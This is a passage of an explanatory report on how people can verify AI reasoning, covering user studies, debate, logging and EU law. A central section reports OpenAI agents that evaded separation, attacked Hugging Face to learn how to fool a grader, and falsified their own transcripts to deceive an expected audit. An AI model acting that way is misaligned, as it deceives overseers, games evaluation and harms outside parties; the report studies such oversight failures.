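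In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Only the two-sided argument reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than a few points.

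All these differences are uncertain because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements. The seven-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance, and so could the increase in the gap for people who saw the full reasoning. But the experiment does show that everyone did poorly. Even the best groups judged only 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin, and people who read the full reasoning still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

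Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor indicator of how accurately they judged the answers. They found the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in only 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for the one-sided argument, even though a different model had written that argument afterwards and it contained no information about how DeepSeek-R1 had worked. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Most of the answers whose reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong, so confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning.

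Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues on general-knowledge questions. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. This fits the verifiability argument, because a reader can check a fact against a source.

### Errors that readers miss

Readers may accept a wrong answer because they missed the faulty step. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined which faults people notice. Each of its 800 participants read one chain of reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable, and was asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had left some chains intact and planted a single kind of error in each of the others.

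| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About one reader in six reported an error in sound reasoning, so some of the 39.4% who reported one when a step was missing were probably guessing. Missing steps were the most common fault Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six models produced on their own. Everyone in the experiment had to answer a direct question about errors, so people reading for their own purposes might notice fewer.

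The tone of the writing also affected error reporting. Phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by roughly 40%. Reported trust stayed the same, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect.

People who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that people who like the conclusion examine the argument less closely. But the participants looked for errors before they rated their agreement, so finding a mistake may have made them agree less. The experiment measured what readers miss, but it had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether people would have judged better without the reasoning.

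### Diagrams of long reasoning

The reasoning in these experiments was short compared with much of what current models write. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small reasoning model averages more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. The paper's software, ReTrace, uses a second language model to divide a chain of thought into phases, such as defining the problem or checking a first answer, and displays them as boxes or a timeline. Users can open any part to read the original text.

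Eighteen people tried the boxes, the timeline and the plain text. With the two displays, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy and found the work easier, but they were no better at judging whether its answer was correct. Of the 18, 17 judged this correctly with the plain text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline.

The problems were too easy to reveal much of a difference. One was to work out how many clips Natalia had sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most people can do without reading any reasoning. Participants were also similarly confident in their judgements with the plain text and the boxes, and the median rating for both was the highest on the scale. Several participants nevertheless told Felder and colleagues in interviews that the displays had made them more certain. ReTrace helped people understand what the model had written, but the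 experiment did not show whether it would help them catch a mistake.

ReasonDiag also marks steps that may be wrong. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026, *When the Chain Breaks*) designed it after asking nine experienced users to find errors in a plain chain of thought. The users complained that the text was too long and repetitive, and that they could not connect conclusions to their premises after the model went back to correct itself. A mathematics student later used ReasonDiag to trace a wrong answer back through 97 steps to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

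The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. None of them did the same tasks with plain text, so these ratings cannot show that the tool improved their accuracy. In a separate test, ReasonDiag marked 80% of the erroneous sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were wrong. A user who accepts every mark would reject a lot of sound reasoning, so people have to learn when to trust the tool's marks as well as the reasoning itself.

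The strongest result for better displays comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), which compared a plain chain of thought with three interactive formats. People using the interactive formats verified the reasoning more accurately and were better at finding the step that was wrong. A graph of the steps worked best. Participants also finished faster with the interactive formats, apparently because they could go straight to the relevant steps. This agrees with the maze studies, since a step that is easier to find takes less effort to check.

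### Radiologists and novices

A model's reasoning might be more useful to experts, who can compare it with their own knowledge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and a short description. Some worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, which gave one group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and a third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

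The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. They were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Two details make that explanation doubtful. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of diagnoses correct) than when it gave a diagnosis alone (75%), so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, the radiologists followed it about equally often with the reasoning (30.4%) and without it (30.6%). If the reasoning had helped them catch errors, the first figure should have been noticeably lower.

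To account for the difference in the quality of the advice, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the group that saw the reasoning still did better. But the reasoning had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which the model had been equally right or wrong in every format. They point out that this comparison excludes cases where the advice may have mattered most. The experiment is good evidence that asking a model for its reasoning produces more useful advice, but weak evidence that reading the reasoning makes experts more critical.

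Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed a wrong first suggestion in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. This is surprising because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. In Palod's experiment, by contrast, seeing arguments on both sides made people accept slightly fewer wrong answers. The results may differ because the list justified each diagnosis without arguing against the first one.

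These experts followed wrong advice less often than Palod's participants when they saw step-by-step reasoning, but the tasks were too different to compare directly. Radiologists had to write a diagnosis, while Palod's participants only had to accept or reject one answer. Palod's experiment offers a better comparison because participants rated how well they knew each problem. Seeing the full reasoning raised their accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9% on problems they said they could not solve, but when they said they knew the answer, they were right 80.0% of the time without any reasoning and 63.6% with it. The second comparison probably rests on few responses, but it fits the idea that people who can check an answer directly have little need for an explanation.

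The improvement among people who could not solve the problem is harder to reconcile with a strict version of Fok and Weld's argument. These people may have noticed that some of the reasoning was hesitant or confused. The reasoning may also have let them verify parts of the solution, since someone who cannot plan a solution in physics can still spot a mistake in arithmetic.

### Reasoning by an unfamiliar method

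None of these experiments deliberately showed people a valid method that no person would use. The questions about reviews, logic and moral behaviour required familiar kinds of judgement, and the radiologists read medical arguments like those they use at work. Palod's participants were the closest to people facing an unfamiliar solution, because many of them could not solve the problems. But the reasoning they read resembled how a human expert might work, and Palod and colleagues suspect this is why people found it convincing.

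The maze results are the most likely to carry over to unfamiliar methods, because participants could check the AI's path against the walls without knowing how the AI had found it. People should be able to check the answer from any unfamiliar method in the same way, if checking it takes much less effort than finding it.

It is less clear whether people would trust an unfamiliar chain of reasoning too much. If familiar phrases and steps make wrong answers persuasive, strange ones might make people more careful, but they might also make people reject right answers, as the commentators nearly did with move 37. Missing steps would probably be even harder to notice than in Park's experiment, since a reader who doesn't know how a method works cannot easily tell which steps are missing.

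Researchers could test this by giving people the same problems, solved by either a standard method or a valid but unfamiliar one, and planting errors in half of each kind of solution. The study of the four chess grandmasters used unfamiliar reasoning, but it counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer every time, so the players never had to recognise a bad one.

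## How can a trail too long for one person be checked?

The people in those experiments could read the whole trail. In August 2026, three researchers reported on a trail that would take a person decades to read. The month before, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI, each a copy of a language model working on a hacking exercise, had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

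METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

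### What the investigators received

OpenAI gave the researchers 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of them fragments of files. Pieced together, the entries made about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The researchers also received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its unedited chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

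By the end of their first visit, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. It then supplied a new set of about 1,200 transcripts, which it found by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and a probable author for six more.

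The fuller set changed their findings. They learned only then that some agents had falsified their own transcripts by making the record show a different command from the one that had run. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them. The agents wanted to deceive an automatic grader that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a grader, so expecting an audit was enough to give the agents a motive to falsify the trail.

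### How they read it

The researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Sol read all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents running on Sol read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote reports totalling well over a thousand pages. The researchers could check only part of these reports against the transcripts because of their length.

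METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. The most direct evidence is Sol's classification of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, so these counts give little evidence of which of the first two mattered more. When Sol had to name one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

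The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Their conclusion is plausible, since many agents were already confident that their exercises had no legitimate solution. But the claim about which motive came first depends heavily on Sol's classifications of chains of thought, which can leave out some of what influenced an agent.

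Sol also made mistakes. One of its agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Most worryingly, Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the other agents on the board. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous".

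About 5% of the attackers were themselves copies of Sol. The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They say they are less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand, though they could not have covered this one in the time available without AI.

### What a random sample can find

A person who cannot read everything can read a random sample. Suppose that 0.1% of the steps in a trail are faulty. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen steps are all sound is about 37%, so the chance of finding at least one fault is about 63%:

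1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

About 3,000 checks would raise this to 95%. The length of the trail hardly affects the result, provided the trail is much longer than the sample.

Sampling is far less useful if only one message matters. A random sample of 1,000 from 70,000 messages has a 1.4% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require reading 66,500. In the Hugging Face case, one agent handed its notes to a successor, which then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. A random sample would probably miss the few messages about that handover, which a reader would need to understand how the agents became organised.

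A sample with no faults can also be falsely reassuring. If 1,000 randomly chosen messages contain no faults, the the true fault rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a trail of 70,000 messages, that would be 210 faulty ones.

The researchers used random sampling to estimate how much of the record they were missing, a task it suits. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. That claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since finding one untraced message in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of almost 5%. But the same method had exposed the much larger gap in the first set.

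### Splitting the trail into parts

An auditor can check every part of a long trail, rather than a random sample of steps, by dividing it among many checkers. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose such a system for chains of thought. A language model first arranges the text into five levels (the overall goal, strategies, tactics, steps and single operations) and records which parts depend on which. Software then checks the simplest parts, such as arithmetic, while language models check harder ones and people check the hardest. Several checkers vote on each part, and the system combines the results into a verdict on the whole trail.

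Voting helps if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose five checkers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. At least three will be right about 99.9% of the time. If all five are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the vote is still right only 95% of the time. Sol's review of its own credulous summary shows how copies can share a blind spot.

The measured results fall well short of this arithmetic. On 200 chains of thought with known errors, the system was 72.4% accurate, while a majority vote of language models reached 68.7% and the best single model 67.7%. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes to imitate dishonest checkers, the system's accuracy fell to 63.4% and the majority vote's to 61.4%. Huang and colleagues write that the system's advantage widens as more votes are corrupted, but in these figures it shrinks from 3.7 points to 2. In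 a separate test of bias, the system scored 34.1% and one model working alone scored 60.9%, although that model strongly favoured its own reasoning.

The test with people gave a better result. Fifteen doctoral students in computer science helped audit solutions to ten school mathematics problems. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. People working without the system scored 0.77, and people, programs and language models working within it scored 0.89. When the system cut the text at random points or after a fixed number of sentences, the score fell to 0.40, so a poor division seems to be worse than none. However, ten easy problems cannot show how well the method would work on a trail that nobody could read alone.

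Dividing the trail also delays checking, since a language model can take 30 to 90 seconds on each of the five stages, or 2.5 to 7.5 minutes in total.

A more basic difficulty is that checkers who each see only one part of a trail may not notice that a step is missing. In an example from a later version, *TRUST* by Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), two models assess a heart patient's risk of a stroke by applying eight rules, and both arrive at the correct score of 2. One of them confuses the patient's age with his weight and a blood measurement, and infers high blood pressure from that measurement even though the doctor's notes state it outright. A checker who saw only one of those steps, along with the notes, could catch the mistake. But the same model also skips a rule, and somebody has to compare the whole trail with the list of rules to catch that.

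Splitting therefore assumes that the conclusion is sound if every part is sound and the parts fit together with nothing missing. TRUST makes the last condition harder to check because it keeps each checker from seeing the full trail, to protect the developer's trade secrets. Of the errors planted in Park and colleagues' experiment, readers were also least likely to notice missing steps.

The 2026 version extends the idea to groups of agents. It maps which agents' outputs influenced which others, so that an auditor can trace a failure to its origin instead of blaming the last agent that worked on the answer. Huang and colleagues report that this method found the root cause in 70% of cases, compared with 54–63% for standard methods.

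### Letting a second model find the weak step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to have an opposing model look for errors. Two models defend different answers and take turns criticising each other. A person then decides which was more truthful, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

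The method can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose one model claims that a trail of 70,000 steps is sound and backs this with ten smaller claims, each covering a tenth of the trail. The opponent disputes one of them, and the first model divides that claim into ten more. Five rounds are enough to reach a single step, because 10⁵ is 100,000, which is more than 70,000. The judge examines that step and the five divisions that led to it. A random sample of the same size would have almost no chance of including the faulty step.

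In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues later tested debate with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while two language models that could read it argued for different answers and quoted from it. The judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable evidence.

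Debate gives weaker results when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used weaker models to judge stronger ones. Debate beat having the judge answer directly when only the debaters could see the source text, but results on other tasks were mixed. An auditor facing a very long trail is closer to the judge who couldn't see the text, because the auditor has access to the trail but in practice doesn't read it.

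Debate assumes that an honest opponent can find the flaw in an argument, but sometimes the opponent knows there is a flaw and still cannot find it. For example, a quick test shows that the product of two enormous primes is not prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and assert that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these ten claims is false but cannot say which, and so loses.

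Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, again divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to name the false one. The prover must then choose a probability to dispute as too high or too low. If the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim 90%. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't reliably gain by disputing any of these probabilities.

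"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities assigned to its steps do not change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong is not stable. Suppose every step is true and the estimator, the debater who assigns the probabilities, gives each one 99.9%. Each estimate is very nearly right, but multiplying them gives the conclusion only a 37% chance. The proof is mathematical, so it does not show how often the arguments that language models produce in practice are stable enough.

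The dispute over the agents' motives would suit a debate between two models. One could argue that an agent attacked Hugging Face to learn about the grader, and the other that it did so to get the answers. Each would cite passages from the transcript, and a person would read those passages instead of accepting Sol's label. The second model would have a reason to challenge the agent's excuses, which might also correct for some of Sol's credulity.

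### Training a model to be easier to check

Splitting and debate leave the original trail as it is. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change how the model writes it. They were responding to a side effect of ordinary training, in which rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. According to OpenAI's summary, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less heavily optimised ones.

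Their alternative uses a small model, the verifier, and a larger one, the prover, which plays two roles. In both roles, the prover earns a reward for solutions that the verifier accepts, but the solutions must be correct when it is "helpful" and wrong when it is "sneaky". The verifier learns from both kinds to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The researchers repeat this over several rounds, so the verifier becomes harder to fool and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can follow.

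People then judged the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements of clarity. A reader who doesn't know which role a model is playing therefore cannot treat clear writing as a sign that the solution is right.

Training for both correctness and clarity improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. A developer might use the more accurate model to find an answer and the clearer one to explain it, but the explanation would then need its own check.

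The method assumes that whatever helps a small model check a solution also helps a person. That held for school mathematics, where the researchers knew the right answers and could train the verifier on them. They would have no such answers for a question like the agents' motives. The training also doesn't reward the model for writing solutions that match its actual reasoning. Finally, a neural-network verifier can accept a wrong solution, whereas the small core of a proof assistant applies fixed rules.

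### What a person knows after a model has read the trail

If a model flags a passage as important, a person can check it by reading the passage. In one search, Sol found ten agents that appeared to have considered warning humans about the attack. The researchers thought only three to six of these cases were genuine, but the false alarms did little harm because ten cases were few enough to examine by hand.

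A person has much less to check when the model reports that it found nothing. Sol's search for falsified transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, so the figure of 96 is a minimum. METR's statement that agents very rarely thought about warning humans has the same weakness, because Sol may have missed some of those thoughts too.

Even so, a model that reads every message and misses many important ones can be more useful than a person who reads a sample carefully. If only one message in 70,000 matters and the model notices important messages half the time, it has a 50% chance of finding that one, compared with 1.4% for a person who reads 1,000 at random.

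The auditor can plant faults in the trail to estimate how many real ones the model misses. Suppose the model finds 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the trail contains about 50 real faults, and the model has missed about ten. Real faults may be harder to find, particularly if an agent has tried to hide them, so the true number could be higher. Huang and colleagues also suggest planting errors, because a checker who approves everything without reading it would otherwise look fairly accurate. They estimate that 70–85% of the parts of a typical chain of thought are correct.

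The researchers could test some of Sol's work more directly. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the researchers had Sol help build software to estimate it. They then hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and compared them with the software's estimates. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, though a few were off by hours where known times were sparse. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions as an outside check.

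A count of how often agents behave in some way depends on how the behaviour is defined, as well as on the reader's skill. Sol found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A person given either number without the definition and some examples cannot tell what Sol counted.

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Using one from another developer is a sensible precaution, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems if both learned from similar text and tend to accept the same unsound claims. A person checking the trail can learn more by reading some of the passages on which the models disagree and a random sample of those that neither flagged.

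## What has to be recorded, and who may read it?

A second model can help people search a very long trail, but only if the trail includes the relevant events and the examiners have access to it. Engineers have to choose what to record before anyone knows what will go wrong. Often a company decides who may read the trail only after something has gone wrong, when disclosure may harm the company.

### What a later examiner needs

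Suppose a program recommends in November that a hospital discharge a patient, and in March the family asks how that happened. Whoever investigates needs the medical notes as they stood in November, because staff will have added to them since. They also need to know which version of the program was running and what it recommended. The hospital has to save the recommendation itself, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, so rerunning the old version may not reproduce it.

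If the program consulted a drug database, the log should contain both the query and the result, because the database may have changed since. Accurate timestamps would show whether a warning about the patient's potassium arrived before or after the recommendation. The log should also record what people did, such as whether a doctor changed the recommendation or approved it after two seconds.

appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* extends the list back to the program's training. It recommends recording the versions of the datasets and giving each training run an identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a particular model. If the program had learned from mislabelled cases, the log for November would not reveal it.

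Even a complete technical log can omit the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, versions and errors are inadequate where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. The hospital's log might record that one doctor approved the discharge, but not that she thought a colleague had examined the patient.

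### Events and reasons

A log of events might record that at 14:03 version 4.2 of a program recommended discharging a patient, and that a doctor approved the recommendation at 14:05. A record of reasons might add that the program recommended discharge because the patient's oxygen level had been normal for two days. An examiner can check the times against the hospital's other computers and the oxygen readings against the patient's notes, but neither check shows that the program based its recommendation on those readings.

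A saved chain of thought proves what the model wrote and when, but not whether the text is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the recommendation. To investigate that, the examiner has to experiment on the model, so the developer needs to preserve the version that wrote the text as well as the text itself.

Some internal data can explain an accident without any written reasons. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that continuously stores sensor data and relevant internal states. If a care robot knocked someone over, its camera data might show the person clearly while its internal state showed that it had classified the person as furniture. Such a recorder works best where engineers have given the internal states a known meaning, which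 most numbers inside a neural network lack.

Winfield and Jirotka argued that investigators need such a recorder to establish responsibility, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without one. A year earlier, the Defense Science Board had left open whether the public would trust robots without one. A recorder could increase trust by helping engineers correct faults, but it could also reduce trust by revealing those faults, which would be the right result if the robot were unreliable.

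### TRACE, a format for reasons

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a standard format for recording reasons. In one of their examples, a rescue team is planning a route through a flood. A computer model confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, but other measurements show that the prediction has little support because conditions differ from those the model knows. A simplified record of such a case, with invented details, might contain:

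| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | A boat can reach the school by the northern route |
| Type of claim | Prediction |
| Evidence | The model gives the route a high chance of success |
| Objection | The model has seen few floods like this one |
| Missing evidence | A current view of the route |
| Verdict | Defer |
| Proposed repair | Send a drone to look |
| Action taken by the planning software | Hold the plan |
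| Revision | The drone finds the route blocked, so the claim fails |

An accompanying rule bars the system from making any lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without a record that contains a verdict. The database rejects records that break the format. It never overwrites an accepted record, so a correction appears as a new revision and the mistaken prediction remains visible.

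The software that receives the verdict decides what happens next. The planning software reads "defer", holds the plan and records that decision. Other software could respond differently to the same verdict, so a record might be enough to justify sending a drone but not a crew. But no software may treat an incomplete or unreadable record as approval.

Chang and Chang say that TRACE does not itself improve a system's reasoning, that their eight-stage procedure for writing records may not be the best one, and that the scores measure compliance with a stated policy, not the quality of reasoning in general. They also describe the flood case as an illustration and leave a full test to future work, so there is no evidence yet that systems using TRACE make better decisions.

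An automatic format check can confirm that the evidence field contains something of the right type, but not that the evidence is true. Any program, including a language model, may write a record. Chang and Chang acknowledge that this seems circular, because much of their paper argues that language models do not really reason. They reply that the format turns a model's text into separate claims that other programs and people can test, and that researchers must measure how reliably models fill in the fields.

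TRACE links the record to the outcome, since the planning software acts on the recorded verdict. The link between the recorded reasons and the model's original proposal is weaker. A model could choose the northern route for one reason, and the program writing the record could record a different one.

### What a hash chain proves

A rule against overwriting records does not help if the company running the database breaks it, but a hash chain lets other people detect the violation. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code called a digest. Each new log entry includes the digest of the previous entry, so a change to one entry affects every digest after it.

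Suppose a simplified log records three commands as the numbers 12, 45 and 30. The log calculates each digest by multiplying the previous digest by 7, adding the new entry and keeping the last two digits. The first digest is 12. The second is 29, the last two digits of 12 × 7 + 45 = 129.

| Entry | Original digest | Digest after changing the first entry to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 45 | 29 | 36 |
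| 30 | 33 | 82 |

Anyone who knows that the last digest was 33 can tell that the log was altered. This toy function is easy to cheat, because a forger who also changed 45 to 38 would get back to 29. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest.

A company that controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate all the later digests. To prevent this, the company can regularly give the latest digest to someone independent, such as a regulator. The digest by itself is not a readable copy of the log, so the company can commit to a record without publishing it. If a court later demands the log, the regulator's copy will show whether the company has changed any of the entries the digest covers.

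A hash chain does not prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything that happened. It would have preserved the false entries written by the agents that attacked Hugging Face as securely as the true ones. A better defence is to have a separate program record each command as it runs and store the record where the agent cannot reach it. An examiner can then compare this record with the agent's transcript and with the logs of any outside computers the agent contacted.

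### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, as well as the safety components of some products. The Act distinguishes between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it professionally.

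*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The law sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. An officer could learn from them which photograph matched and who confirmed it, but not which facial features the system had relied on.

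Other articles cover what people can do with the logs and outputs:

| Article | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 13 | Providers must supply instructions that help deployers interpret the output. Where applicable, these describe how the system can provide information to explain its output and how to collect and interpret the logs. |
| 14 | The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. |
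| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. |
| 26 | Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, with a similar exception. |
| 86 | People whom certain decisions significantly harm, in their own view, may demand a clear explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. |

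None of these articles expressly requires a record of the system's reasoning. Article 86 comes closest, but a bank might satisfy it by explaining that missed payments lowered an applicant's credit score and that the score counted heavily against the applicant. The bank could write that explanation after the applicant asked for it. One could argue that Article 12 covers a chain of thought when people need it to trace how a system works, because the logs have to suit the system's purpose, but the article refers to events, not reasons.

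The six-month minimum may also be too short for some disputes. If the family in the hospital example waited until June to ask about a decision made in November, the logs might already be gone, unless medical law or the system's purpose required the hospital to keep them longer.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The logging requirement now starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring (a 16-month delay), and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I (a 12-month delay). Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was originally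 due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the other rules apply.

The Act also excludes some of the systems for which an audit trail matters most. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would include many of the machines that Zacharias and colleagues had in mind. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so the logging duties would probably not have applied to them.

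Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants to close part of this gap. After that attack and several others, he called for laws requiring companies to report incidents, government powers to investigate serious ones, and more visibility into how companies use AI internally.

### Different readers

A patient, an engineer and an accident investigator need different records. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, therefore sets separate levels for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. The levels run from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5.

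For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something, much as a doctor could type WHY to MYCIN. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a hypothetical situation. The standard does not require every system to reach the highest level for every group, so a designer can give accident investigators detailed technical data without showing it to bystanders.

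### What developers show

Many AI companies already let some readers see more of a model's reasoning than others. In Redwood Research's experiments with hints, the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models gave only summaries of their reasoning. People who run a model with openly available weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read its full chain of thought.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it chose not to show users the raw chain of thought. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It did not want to train the chain of thought to follow company policies or users' preferences, but it also did not want users to see the unfiltered result.

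Anthropic at first made the opposite choice and showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly so that people could understand and check the model's answers. But in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), it warned that attackers might use this reasoning to find ways around the model's safeguards. It also speculated that a model might think differently, or hide some thoughts, if it learned in training that people would see them. Later Claude models showed summaries instead.

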